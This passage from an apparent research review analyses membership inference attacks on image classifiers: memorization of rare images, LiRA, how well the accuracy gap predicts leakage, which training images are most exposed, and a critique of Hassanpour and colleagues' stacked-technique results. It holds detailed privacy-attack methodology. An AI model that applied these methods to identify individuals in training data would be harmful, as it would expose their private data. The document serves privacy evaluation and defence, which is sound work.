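These results show that memorizing single images helps a model classify some new ones, but not how close it could get to the same accuracy by other means, such as collecting more examples of the rare subtypes. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

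Differentially private training limits how much a model can depend on any single image, so it shows what happens when memorization is restricted. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analysed DP-SGD mathematically for a small two-layer network. It found that clipping and noise both weaken memorization, and that test error is much higher on long-tailed data than overall. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 agreed with this analysis. The noise also interferes with learning common patterns, so the total accuracy lost in private training does not measure how much memorization contributes.

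### How better generalization could expose more images

A technique that helps a model learn from a single rare example could raise both the model's accuracy and that example's membership inference risk. This is an inference from the long-tail argument. Neither Feldman nor Feldman and Zhang added a generalization technique and then ran a membership attack.

Return to the owl seen from below, with invented probabilities that a model classifies it correctly.

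| | Trained on the image | Not trained on it | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 40% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Technique that learns more from the single example | 95% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Technique that learns more from other birds | 95% | 80% | 0.15 |

Both techniques could improve accuracy on new pictures of owls from below. The improvement from the first depends on having this particular picture in the training set, so a correct and confident prediction is strong evidence of membership. With the second, the model would usually recognize the owl even without training on this picture, so the same prediction is weak evidence.

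Feldman's long-tail theory assumes that the label of a rare subtype is hard to infer from the rest of the data, which makes increased exposure more likely. A technique can weaken that assumption, for example when augmentation makes a common image resemble a rare one. The theory therefore explains how generalization can increase exposure, but does not imply that it always will. Test accuracy rises in both cases, so it cannot show whether exposure has increased.

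### Comparing models by their gaps

Even if the gap cannot identify exposed images, a developer might still be able to use it to judge which of several models leaks more. Three teams tested this with LiRA and reached conclusions that at first seem to conflict.

Carlini and colleagues trained convolutional networks and Wide ResNets (residual networks with extra channels in each layer) of several sizes on CIFAR-10, with different optimizers and augmentations. Models with larger gaps tended to be more vulnerable, but LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR differed by a factor of 100 between some models with identical gaps. More accurate models also tended to leak more. Size may explain part of this, because larger models were more vulnerable within both families. The optimizer made little difference.

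In their comparison across datasets, AUC rose with the gap between training and test accuracy, but TPR at low FPR did not always do so. All the models had 100% training accuracy, with test accuracies of 90% on CIFAR-10, 65% on ImageNet and 60% on CIFAR-100. At low FPRs, the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than the ImageNet models, although their gap was only 10 points, compared with 35 for ImageNet.

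Li and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied only the augmentation, including methods that alter labels. The correlations mentioned earlier between the gap and attack success were 0.708 for a simple confidence attack and 0.221 for LiRA. Based on the squares of these correlations, a linear fit on the gap explains 50% of the variation in success for the simple attack but only 5% for LiRA. The measures also seem to differ, since Li and colleagues scored the confidence attack by balanced accuracy and LiRA mainly by TPR at 0.1% FPR.

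The weak correlation also reflects how similar the models' average gaps were, ranging only from 6.7 to 7.4 points across the eight augmentation settings on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also tested four kinds of adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it. These models had gaps of 11 to 17 points, and LiRA identified more members in all of them. Calculated from the averages for each method, the correlation between gap and TPR is about 0.48 for the eight augmentation settings and 0.96 for all twelve methods, so the gap was a good guide to large differences but not to small ones.

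Methods with similar gaps could still differ greatly in risk. On CIFAR-100, two of the methods that alter labels produced gaps of 27.8 and 28.1 points, but LiRA identified 39% of members for one and 20% for the other.

Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, attacked more than 1,000 models that shared an architecture and a training set but were trained with different methods. The attack's success rose clearly with the gap. Its TPR at 0.1% FPR differed by up to a factor of ten between models with equal gaps, and by up to a factor of 100 between models with equal test accuracy. They concluded that the gap predicts vulnerability better than test accuracy does, which does not mean it is the best possible predictor.

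| | Carlini and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Rahmani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | several types and sizes | ResNet-18 for the main CIFAR results | ResNet-18 |
| What varied | architecture, optimizer, augmentation | augmentation | training method |
| Relation between gap and LiRA's success | upward trend | weak correlation over a narrow range | clear upward trend |
| Difference in TPR at nearly equal gaps | up to 100-fold | about 1.6-fold on CIFAR-10, 2-fold on CIFAR-100 | up to 10-fold |

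Rahmani and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that Carlini and colleagues found more variation because their models trained on different images, some of which were easier to attack than others. The differences in architecture and size are at least as plausible an explanation, since Rahmani and colleagues held both constant.

The two teams agree more than this dispute suggests. Among models with the same gap, Rahmani and colleagues found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to attack. With equal gaps, the model with higher test accuracy must also have higher training accuracy. A model with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy has fitted even its hardest training images, while one with 90% and 80% misclassifies a tenth of its training images. This probably makes the hardest images easier to detect in the first model, although the study did not examine individual images.

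Rahmani and colleagues also plotted attack success against the difference between test loss and training loss. The trend was smoother than with accuracy, but attack success still varied up to tenfold between models with the same loss difference. The difference changes little when training loss falls from low to almost zero. For models A and B in the earlier table, the loss differences are only 0.11 and 0.21, although their loss ratios are far apart. Jebreel and Sánchez found a strong relationship between the loss ratio and LiRA's success, and they propose using the ratio to monitor risk without running an attack. But the ratio is calculated from two averages, so it can't show whether one patient's photograph is exposed. A developer who needs to know that has to compare models trained with and without the photograph.

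## Which training images are most exposed

Training models with and without each image takes a lot of computing, so several teams have looked for features that exposed images share. Most of their evidence suggests that these images are unlike the rest of the training set, although different attacks often identify different ones.

### Images with few neighbours

In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018), Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked models whose training and test accuracies differed by about one percentage point or less. They argued that an attacker can detect an image only if its influence on the model is unique. If many similar images would have had the same effect, the attacker cannot tell which of them was in the training set, even if the effect is large.

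To find images with a unique influence, they trained reference models, which are shadow models that have not trained on the image being tested. They ran each image through all of these models and joined the raw class scores into one list for each image. Two images counted as neighbours if their lists, treated as vectors, pointed in nearly the same direction. They then selected images that would have, on average, fewer than 0.1 neighbours in the target's training set.

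Only 16 of 20,000 MNIST digits met this condition. The team tested each one on 100 models, half of which had been trained on it. The attack flagged an image if the target model's loss on it was lower than about 99% of the losses expected from the reference models. It correctly flagged the image in 591 of the 800 cases where the model had been trained on it (74%) and wrongly flagged it in 42 of the other 800. Its precision was 93%, but only because members and non-members were equally common. With a much stricter threshold, the attack identified 195 of the 800 member cases with no false alarms.

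More images than these 16 are at risk. When the team relaxed the condition to include 52 images, the attack still identified 68% of members with 91% precision. Long and colleagues caution that their procedure cannot find every vulnerable image.

More accurate models exposed the selected images more. When the team trained for a tenth as long, test accuracy was 96% and the attack identified 6% of members. Full training raised these figures to 98% and 74%, while the accuracy gap stayed at about one point. The selection procedure picked 28 images for the shorter training and 16 for the longer, but this is unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference in the attack's results. A simpler network that the team trained on Google's cloud service was eight points less accurate on test data. Only one image met the selection condition for this network, and the attack identified it in 4% of the models trained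 on it.

Weight decay, also called L2 regularization, reduced the number of selected images from 52 to one. With a coefficient of 0.001, test accuracy rose by a point, and the attack still identified the remaining image in about 55% of the models trained on it. For a coefficient of 0.01, Long and colleagues report in one passage that the attack identified an image with 100% precision in 34% of the models trained on it (17 of 50), but their detailed results put the share at 4% (two of 50). The experiment therefore shows that an image can remain exposed under weight decay, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how exposed. The selection procedure may also explain part of the fall from 52 images to one, because weight decay changes the scores used to find neighbours.

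### Atypical images and the problem with low loss

Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, studied what exposed photographs have in common. They trained a DenseNet, a network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, on CIFAR-10 with weight decay and dropout. Of the settings they tried, this one had the highest test accuracy, 91.8%, but its training accuracy was still about eight points higher, at 99.9%. They chose a loss threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members as members, and treated the training images with losses below it as the most vulnerable.

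They then plotted the images with t-SNE, a two-dimensional mapping method designed to keep images with similar internal features close together. Most of the selected images lay at the edges of their class clusters. Examples included a cat behind a red net, a tiny bird in a blue sky and a horse with a rider. The team also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. These pixels usually showed the object itself in typical images, but in the vulnerable ones they often showed an incidental detail, such as the net, a car's rear light or people riding on a truck. Khalil and colleagues concluded that the model had memorized such details.

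This account of exposed images is plausible, but the selection method is weak because global loss thresholds tend to select easy images and miss memorized ones. In Jebreel and Sánchez's CIFAR-10 experiments, such a threshold did no better than chance at an FPR of 0.1%. If the threshold also did no better than chance on the DenseNet, the selected images would be the 1% of members with the lowest losses, and 1% of non-members would have losses just as low.

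Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, found that a high training loss is a better sign of vulnerability than a low one. They ranked a small CIFAR-10 network's training images by loss and compared the ranking with LiRA's results. The 5% of images with the highest losses included 54% of the 1% that LiRA ranked most vulnerable, about eleven times as many as a random 5% would include. The most exposed training images therefore tend to be those the model still fits relatively poorly, whereas Khalil and colleagues selected those with the lowest losses.

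The findings are partly compatible. A model that fits almost all of its training data may reach a very low loss on a strange photograph by relying on a detail such as the red net. Both a loss threshold and LiRA could then identify the photograph as a training image, but the threshold would still miss strange training photographs with moderate losses.

The t-SNE map and Grad-CAM cannot establish which of the selected images are exposed. A t-SNE map distorts distances, so an image at the edge of a cluster is not necessarily hard to classify. Grad-CAM can show that the model relied on the net in the photograph, but not whether a model trained without that photograph would have done the same. Running LiRA on the selected images would test their exposure more directly. For now, the experiments that compared models trained with and without an image are better evidence that unusual images are the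 most exposed.

### Rare, mislabelled and under-represented images

An image can be unusual because it shows something rare, has the wrong label, or comes from a group with few examples in the training set, and the right response depends on which of these reasons applies.

A correctly labelled picture of an owl taken from below may help a model recognize other such owls, so removing it can reduce accuracy. A picture of a dog labelled "cat" is rarely useful, but it can be even more exposed. Models that were not trained on it will usually predict "dog", so a confident prediction of "cat" is strong evidence of membership. Correcting the label removes this evidence while keeping the picture in the training set.

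Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, tested this extreme case by adding 300 deliberately mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 training set. LiRA identified almost the same mislabelled images as an attack that subtracts a shadow model's loss from the target model's loss, with an overlap of 97%. Shokri and colleagues' attack did worse on these images than on ordinary members because its training data contained no mislabelled examples. A defence can therefore appear to protect mislabelled images simply because the attack used to test it is bad at finding them.

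It is harder to tell how exposed blurred or noisy images are. Khalil and colleagues suggest that they may resist attacks, but also include noisy images among their most vulnerable examples. Both could be true. Training on an image may barely change the model's output if the image is so unclear that the model never learns its label. If the model does learn the label, the output may change a great deal, because the rest of the training set would not have led to the same prediction.

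Images of an underrepresented group can be at greater risk even if they would look ordinary in another dataset. A photograph of a mole on dark skin has few similar images in a training set of mostly pale skin, but could have thousands in a more balanced one. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential*, cite work by Kulynych and colleagues on how vulnerability differs between population subgroups, and warn that an attack with a low overall AUC can still work well on a subset of images.

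Suppose that 400 of 10,000 members belong to one group, and that an attack scores 200 of those 400 above every non-member but can only guess for everyone else. Its overall AUC is

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51.

This looks almost harmless, even though half of the group is completely exposed. Zhao and colleagues propose reporting the size of the largest subset on which an attack reaches a chosen AUC or accuracy. This measure would show that some images are at risk, but the subset might not match any social group. To find out whether a model exposes one group of patients more than another, a developer has to measure the attack's success separately for each group.

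### Removing exposed images can expose others

Deleting the most vulnerable images and retraining the model prevents it from revealing anything it could only have learned from them, but often exposes other images. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) gave this phenomenon its name because removing one layer of exposed images reveals another. Long and colleagues recommend detecting and removing vulnerable images as part of a wider defence, and Khalil and colleagues list removal as an option. Dorseuil and colleagues reject it as a solution because of the further exposure.

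An image's exposure depends on what the model could have learned from the other images. Suppose the training set has two pictures of owls photographed from below, one clear and one half hidden by branches. Learning the half-hidden owl's label usually helps the model recognize the clear one, but the reverse doesn't help much.

| | Trained on the image | Not trained on it | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|
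| Hidden owl | 95% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Clear owl, with the hidden owl in the training set | 95% | 70% | 0.25 |
| Clear owl, after removal of the hidden owl | 95% | 10% | 0.85 |

The developer removes the hidden owl because its score is high. The clear owl is now the only picture of its kind, so models that have not trained on it would be less likely to classify it correctly. A correct prediction on it therefore becomes much stronger evidence of membership, even though the developer's model may still classify it exactly as before.

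Not every deletion should have this effect. Removing a mislabelled image of a dog might make nearby images less exposed, because the wrong label no longer interferes with learning their labels. A test of outlier removal, such as the one Hassanpour and colleagues ran, therefore needs a new attack on the remaining images, because scores from before the removal can't show how their exposure changed.

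Khalil and colleagues instead propose changing the model's outputs. When someone submits an image far from the centre of its predicted class, their method blends the image's raw scores with those of the class centre. This reduced attack AUC from 56.0% to 53.8% for the DenseNet with weight decay and dropout, without changing test accuracy. But they tested only simple attacks based on loss and entropy, and an attacker who knew about the blending might be able to work around it.

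Even if the model's answer for one image is changed, the image also still influences the model's other predictions. Long and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes exploit this influence without submitting the image itself. On MNIST, an attacker using altered versions of one digit detected its membership in only 2% of the models trained on it, compared with 100% using the digit itself. But on a table of census records, an attacker using indirect queries detected one person's record in 14% of models, although a direct query detected it in none.

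### How stable is the label "vulnerable"?

Protecting a fixed list of vulnerable images will not work if the set changes whenever someone retrains the model. Jebreel and Sánchez tested whether it changes by running LiRA on CIFAR-10 twelve times, using 256 models per run and the same settings but different random seeds. They compared the images that LiRA identified in each run at a fixed false positive rate. They also ranked all 50,000 images by how much LiRA's typical score differed between models trained with and without each image.

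| Images selected in each run | Selected in both of two runs | Selected in either of two runs | Selected in all 12 runs | Selected in any of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified at 0.001% FPR | 954 | 2,142 | 367 | 4,833 |
| Identified at 0.1% FPR | 4,239 | 8,454 | 2,748 | 18,132 |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 330 | 670 | 134 | 1,153 |
| Top 10% of the ranking | 4,157 | 5,843 | 2,633 | 7,851 |

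At the stricter FPR, only 7.6% of the images that at least one run identified were identified by all 12. The overlap fell to 2.5% when the team also varied the training method and architecture. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that one run cannot reliably identify a small set of vulnerable images. For the same reason, a list made for one training method may not apply to a model trained with another.

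Yet the table also shows that many of the most exposed images are the same from run to run. Two LiRA rankings shared 330 of their top 500 images, while two random selections of 500 from the 50,000 would share about five. All twelve rankings had 134 images in common, while twelve random selections would almost certainly have none. Of the images that missed the top 1% in one run but reached it in another, about 90% were still in the top 6% of the run they missed. A developer who wants to protect the most exposed images should therefore choose a wider group than the top 1%, or combine several runs.

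Wang and colleagues examined a different source of disagreement, the randomness in the attacks themselves. They kept the target model fixed and repeated seven attacks with different random seeds. One of the attacks, a simple loss threshold, involves no randomness and always selected the same images. For the other six, the average overlap between two repetitions was below 40% at a false positive rate of 10%. Jebreel and Sánchez cite this as a result at 0.1%, but Wang and colleagues write the rate as a proportion, so their 0.1 means 10%.

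The disagreement was greater at stricter settings. At an FPR of 0.1%, most attacks consistently identified fewer than ten of the 15,000 members. Different attacks also tended to find different images, and combining four of them raised the TPR from 1.0% for the best single attack to as much as 5.6%. Wang and colleagues used only 20 shadow models for LiRA, compared with Jebreel and Sánchez's 256, which may have weakened its results. Still, one attack's failure to identify an image in a single run is poor evidence that the image is safe.

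Repeated attacks agreed much more on some extreme cases. When Wang and colleagues reran the attack that subtracts a shadow model's loss, the sets of mislabelled images it found overlapped by more than 90%. Some images therefore stand out every time, while many others are so close to the threshold that chance determines whether they count as vulnerable.

### Estimating the risk of a single image

The risk to an image is partly predictable before an attacker queries the target model. Zhao and colleagues rank images by their loss gap, which is the average loss under reference models trained without the image minus the average under those trained with it. If the loss is capped at B, they prove that the best loss-based test for one image has an error rate of at most

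1/2 − (loss gap) / 2B,

when members and non-members are equally common. With B = 5 and a gap of 2, the error rate is at most 30%, compared with 50% for guessing. The limit works in only one direction, since an image with no average gap can still be exposed if its losses vary differently with and without training. In practice, the ranking let attackers find a given number of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.1% with at least 83% fewer queries to the target.

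This still requires many reference models. Dorseuil and colleagues estimate the gap from a single trained model, starting with linear regression, where they can calculate it exactly. If n is the number of training examples and d the number of features, the expected loss gap for one example is approximately

2ε²h / (n − d).

Here ε measures how far the example's label is from the true underlying relationship, and h measures how unusual its features are. Tripling ε and doubling h makes the gap about 18 times as large, which matches the idea that isolated and poorly predicted examples are the most exposed. The gap shrinks as the training set grows.

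Deep networks have no such exact formula, so the team applies an approximation to the last layer only. For a model with two classes that gives the correct one a probability of p, their simpler score is

h(1 − p) / p,

where h is now the image's leverage, a measure of how strongly its own label affects the model's prediction for it. At the same leverage, an image classified correctly with a probability of 88% scores about 13 times as high as one at 99%. A second version divides the score by 1 − h, which matters mainly for images whose features have almost nothing in common with the rest.

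To test the scores, Dorseuil and colleagues trained 200 reference models for each dataset and used LiRA to find the 1% of training images whose membership it inferred most accurately. They then checked how many of these images were in the top 5% by each single-model score. A random 5% of the training images would include 5% of them on average.

| Dataset and model | Highest training loss | Largest gradient | Simpler leverage score | Second leverage score |
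|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| BloodMNIST, pretrained network | 74.3% | 82.3% | 87.1% | 90.4% |

The leverage scores agreed with LiRA best on BloodMNIST, a collection of blood-cell images, where only the network's last layer was trained. That is the layer the approximation covers. On CIFAR-100, the scores missed more than 60% of the images that LiRA found most exposed.

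Running LiRA a second time would be far more reliable than using leverage scores. Jebreel and Sánchez's figures suggest that about 95% of the images in the first run's top 1% would rank in the second run's top 6%, although they used a different network. But computing leverage scores takes between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the time needed to train 200 shadow models, so the scores are useful for choosing which images to test first. A clinic could not use a low score to assure a patient that their photograph is safe.

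## Stacked training techniques that narrowed the accuracy gap and raised AUC

Hassanpour and colleagues (2025, *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*; preprint December 2024) added six generalization techniques to one training procedure and attacked the model after each addition. By the end, their CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy gap was about a quarter of a percentage point, but the attack's AUC had risen from 0.55 to 0.65. They attribute the rise to vulnerable training images that the model memorizes despite the techniques, but their measurements better fit a change that extends beyond those images.

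### Six techniques, one after another

De and colleagues had proposed the first five techniques in 2022 to make differentially private classifiers more accurate. The team kept their order and put sharpness-aware training last:

1. Group normalization replaces batch normalization.
2. The batch size changes to the best of several candidates, which in ordinary training was 32 images for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100.
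3. Weight standardization rescales the weights of each filter in a convolutional layer to a fixed mean and spread.
4. Multiple augmentations give the model 16 altered copies of each image.
5. Parameter averaging is another name for weight averaging.
6. Sharpness-aware training replaces ordinary gradient descent with SAM.

The team trained a 16-layer Wide ResNet from scratch for CIFAR-10 and used a 28-layer version pretrained on ImageNet for CIFAR-100. They stopped ordinary training early to prevent overfitting, and they report the median of five runs.

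Each model was tested with four attacks. Two apply a threshold, one to the model's highest confidence and the other to the entropy of its output. The other two train a classifier on the outputs of a single shadow model, one using a small neural network and the other a random forest. The reported AUC is the highest of the four, which nearly always came from the neural network.

| Techniques so far | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Gap (points) | AUC | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | Gap (points) | AUC |
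|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.13% | 1.39 | 0.55 | 67.62% | 11.13 | 0.58 |
| + group normalization | 76.08% | 0.96 | 0.55 | 73.05% | 9.23 | 0.59 |
| + tuned batch size | 83.70% | 0.68 | 0.54 | 81.50% | 6.84 | 0.64 |
| + weight standardization | 84.30% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 82.70% | 6.46 | 0.65 |
| + multiple augmentations | 91.58% | 0.41 | 0.63 | 89.40% | 5.38 | 0.64 |
| + parameter averaging | 91.64% | 0.35 | 0.63 | 90.37% | 5.13 | 0.66 |
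| + sharpness-aware training | 92.30% | 0.26 | 0.65 | 91.09% | 4.88 | 0.66 |

The gap shrank because test accuracy rose slightly more than training accuracy, not because the model fitted its training images less closely. Adding the gap to test accuracy gives a training accuracy of about 72.5% for the CIFAR-10 baseline and 92.6% for the final model, a rise of about 20 points, while test accuracy rose by 21. These sums are approximate because the team measured the gap on validation images.

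Almost none of the attack's success on CIFAR-10 came from the accuracy gap. An attacker who flags every correctly classified image gets an AUC of 0.5 plus half the gap. That is 0.507 for the baseline and 0.501 for the final model, so the rest of the 0.65 must come from differences in the model's confidence. On CIFAR-100, the same attack would reach 0.556 against the baseline, not far below the measured 0.58. Against the final model it would reach only 0.524, while the measured AUC was 0.66. The techniques reduced the membership signal from the accuracy gap but increased other signals by more.

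### The jump at weight standardization

On CIFAR-10, the first two techniques raised test accuracy by 12.6 points but left AUC practically unchanged. The third, weight standardization, raised AUC from 0.54 to 0.67, although test accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, no more than the variation between runs. The next three techniques lowered AUC slightly.

The jump seems real for this network and this combination of techniques, rather than a faulty measurement of one model, because the next three models also used weight standardization and had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.65. The effect did not carry over to other settings. On CIFAR-100, the same step raised AUC by 0.01, and the largest rise came from tuning the batch size.

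Hassanpour and colleagues also tested each technique alone on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.13% | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Group normalization only | 76.08% | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Tuned batch size only | 78.47% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Weight standardization only | 73.19% | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Multiple augmentations only | 79.83% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Parameter averaging only | 72.26% | 1.24 | 0.55 |
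| Sharpness-aware training only | 72.84% | 1.13 | 0.55 |

Applied separately, every technique narrowed the accuracy gap, and four of the six left AUC unchanged. The separate AUC changes add up to 0.05, half the rise from the full combination, so the techniques probably interact. The team acknowledges that it tested only one order and no combinations that leave out some of the earlier techniques. The 0.13 change at the third step therefore reflects adding weight standardization after group normalization and batch-size tuning, and it might have appeared at a different step in a different order.

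Small differences in these results mean little. For a colour-skewed version of CIFAR-10 with only group normalization added, the AUC is 0.83 in the step-by-step results and 0.85 in the results for single techniques. The final rise from 0.63 to 0.65 is no larger than this discrepancy, so it is weak evidence that sharpness-aware training raises AUC. The jump when weight standardization is added is more than six times as large as the discrepancy.

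By contrast, *Exploring Machine Learning Privacy/Utility trade-off from a hyperparameters Lens* (2023) found that batch and layer normalization weakened the attack in most tests, and attributed this to less overfitting. Those methods rescale the values passing through a network, as group normalization does, whereas weight standardization rescales the weights. The two results are compatible, but together they show that normalization neither always raises nor always lowers the risk.

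The most likely explanation for the jump is that weight standardization changed the model's confidence without changing which images it classified correctly. Comparing average training and test losses would test this explanation. If it is right, the loss ratio should have risen sharply at the third step while the accuracy gap hardly moved.

### Where AUC did not rise

The team repeated the full sequence on three other collections and with differential privacy at ε = 8. CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-100S are versions of the CIFAR collections with an artificial bias. In half of the classes, 95% of the training images are in colour and 5% in grey, and in the other half the shares are reversed. The table gives their accuracy on colour test images. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, in which the model has to recognize attributes such as smiling. Its "accuracy" in the table is mean average precision,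 which measures how well the model ranks images with an attribute above images without it.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | AUC, ordinary training | Accuracy, private training | AUC, private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.1% → 92.3% | 0.55 → 0.65 | 49.5% → 81.1% | 0.55 → 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.6% → 91.1% | 0.58 → 0.66 | 41.4% → 83.8% | 0.57 → 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10S | 67.3% → 86.8% | 0.85 → 0.85 | 53.8% → 65.4% | 0.85 → 0.82 |
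| CIFAR-100S | 57.9% → 72.1% | 0.76 → 0.71 | 19.4% → 37.2% | 0.65 → 0.68 |
| CelebA | 74.3% → 77.8% | 0.62 → 0.59 | 54.6% → 66.1% | 0.54 → 0.53 |

The techniques improved accuracy in all ten settings and raised AUC in three. The AUC increases on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the largest changes in the table but are not typical.

CelebA is the most useful counterexample because its images are real photographs of faces with no artificial skew. Average AUC fell by 0.03 across all attributes, and from 0.69 to 0.65 for attributes at least 80% associated with one gender. The recipe differed slightly because the listed settings for CelebA don't include multiple augmentations and the network was pretrained on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 network was also pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining alone does not explain why AUC rose on CIFAR-100 but fell on CelebA.

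The results on CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-100S are harder to interpret. The training images in a mostly colour class are 95% colour, but the team tested accuracy on one set that was all colour and another that was all grey. Suppose the attack drew its non-members equally from both. An attacker could then flag every image whose colouring matches the majority of its class. This would catch 95% of members and wrongly flag 50% of non-members, for an AUC of

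(1 + 0.95 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.725,

without any sign that the model had trained on a particular image. If the training images were only 75% colour or grey, the figure would be 0.625. The team found that AUC was higher with stronger skew, and they concluded that biased training data makes individuals easier to detect. A difference in colouring between members and non-members would produce the same pattern.

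The colour imbalance would also explain why differential privacy did so little on CIFAR-10S, where the private model's AUC was still 0.82 after all six techniques. Hassanpour and colleagues infer that biased data severely compromises differential privacy's protection. But the formal guarantee holds for any training set, including a biased one. It covers single images and was not designed to hide that most pictures in a class were in colour. Colour cannot account for the whole result, because 0.82 is well above 0.725, but these AUCs are a poor measure of how much the model memorises about single images.

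On the ordinary CIFAR datasets, private training gives the best evidence that a model with a larger accuracy gap can be less vulnerable to membership inference. After all six techniques, the private CIFAR-10 model had a gap of 1.94 points and an AUC of 0.53, while the non-private model had a gap of 0.26 points and an AUC of 0.65. But the private model was 11 points less accurate. The last step in private training used a version of sharpness-aware training that needs no additional privacy budget. It was more accurate than DP-SGD at every ε tested, by 0.7 to 2.6 points.

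The techniques also increased bias, a problem separate from membership risk. The team measured how unevenly a model assigned each class to colour and grey test images, on a scale from 0 (evenly) to 0.5. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10S, this bias rose from 0.01 to 0.09 while AUC ended at its starting value, so bias and membership risk need separate tests.

### Could a few vulnerable images cause the rise?

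Hassanpour and colleagues argue that generalization techniques may fail to protect vulnerable images, some of which the model memorizes early in training. That may well be true, but it can't explain a 0.10 rise in AUC if only a few images are vulnerable.

AUC is an average over members. Each member has some probability of outranking a random non-member, and AUC is the mean of those probabilities. Suppose the techniques change the scores of a share f of the members and leave all other scores alone. If the affected members start at the average of 0.55 and end at A, then

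rise in AUC = f × (A − 0.55).

A cannot exceed 1, so a rise of 0.10 requires f to be at least 0.10/0.45, or 22%. In a training set of 50,000 images, that is about 11,000 images. Rounding in the published AUCs could reduce the minimum to 20%. For the rise from 0.58 to 0.66 on CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives a minimum of 19%.

Other assumptions change the number but not the conclusion.

| Affected members' chance of outranking a non-member | Smallest share of members | Images out of 50,000 |
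|---|---|---|
| From 0.55 to 1 | 22% | 11,100 |
| From 0.55 to 0.80 | 40% | 20,000 |
| From 0 to 1 | 10% | 5,000 |

The last row is the most favourable to the team's explanation but very unrealistic. It requires 5,000 images to move from below every non-member to above every non-member.

The explanation could still hold if the vulnerable group were large, and Feldman and Zhang estimated substantial memorization for about a third of ImageNet's training images. But this attack would also have had to rank thousands of odd images above every ordinary non-member, which would be surprising. It applies one learned rule to all images, and in Li and colleagues' comparison, attacks of that kind were worst at finding strongly memorized images when false positives had to be kept low.

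A small change in many images is more plausible. If member and non-member scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.55 corresponds to means 0.18 standard deviations apart, and 0.65 corresponds to 0.54. The distributions still overlap heavily, and no single member needs to stand out. The same rise would occur if the means stayed the same and the spread fell to a third of its original value. AUC also rises if the model becomes less confident on non-members while its confidence on members stays the same.

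None of this shows that the most vulnerable images were safe. They may have become more exposed at the same time, with little effect on the average. TPR at a low FPR would help show whether they did, but the team report only AUC.

### The airplane

The direct evidence for early memorization is one airplane image from the CIFAR-10 training set. The team chose it because the attack estimated a high probability that it was in the training set. They tracked that probability throughout training, with and without the techniques and with and without differential privacy. They report that in ordinary training, the model memorized the image well before early stopping would have ended the run.

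This is a useful warning about early stopping, which depends on average performance on validation images and so cannot account for a single training image. But the team use "memorization" in Feldman's sense, which a high membership probability does not establish. A model that had never trained on a clear picture of an airplane against the sky might still classify it confidently, which would give the picture a high membership probability. Establishing memorization would require a comparison with models trained without that picture, which the team did not make.

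Selecting the picture for its high score is also a problem, because some image will always score highest, even under a weak attack. Showing that the techniques leave particular images more exposed would require choosing a group of images in advance and comparing their scores across many models trained with and without the techniques.

### Removing 15,000 images

In another experiment, the team removed the 5,000 training images that the attack most confidently classified as members, retrained the model and attacked it again. They did this three times, removing 10%, 11.1% and then 12.5% of the remaining images. Accuracy fell, and bias tended to increase on the skewed datasets. AUC stayed level or fell slightly, which the team interpreted as the onion effect.

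Some change in the remaining images is likely. Take a model with an AUC of 0.65 and suppose that the top 10% of its members outrank every non-member. Without those members, and with all other scores unchanged, AUC would be

(0.65 − 0.10 × 1) / 0.90 = 0.61.

After the second and third removals, the same calculation gives 0.56 and 0.50. An AUC that stays nearly level suggests that retraining made the remaining images easier to detect.

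The onion effect is one possible reason. Another is that the training set shrank from 50,000 to 35,000 images over the successive models, and each image generally has more influence in a smaller training set. Removing 5,000 random images at each stage instead would separate the two explanations.

The team call the removed images outliers, but some may have been ordinary pictures with many close neighbours, because the attack applied one rule to every image. An attack that adjusts to each image, run before and after each removal, would give a clearer answer.

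### The two studies cited in support

Hassanpour and colleagues write that their finding agrees with earlier research in which generalization techniques were less effective at protecting vulnerable samples. They cite two studies. Long and colleagues draw that conclusion in the abstract of the first, but their weight-decay experiment supports only the claim that some risk remains after regularization, not that regularization increases it.

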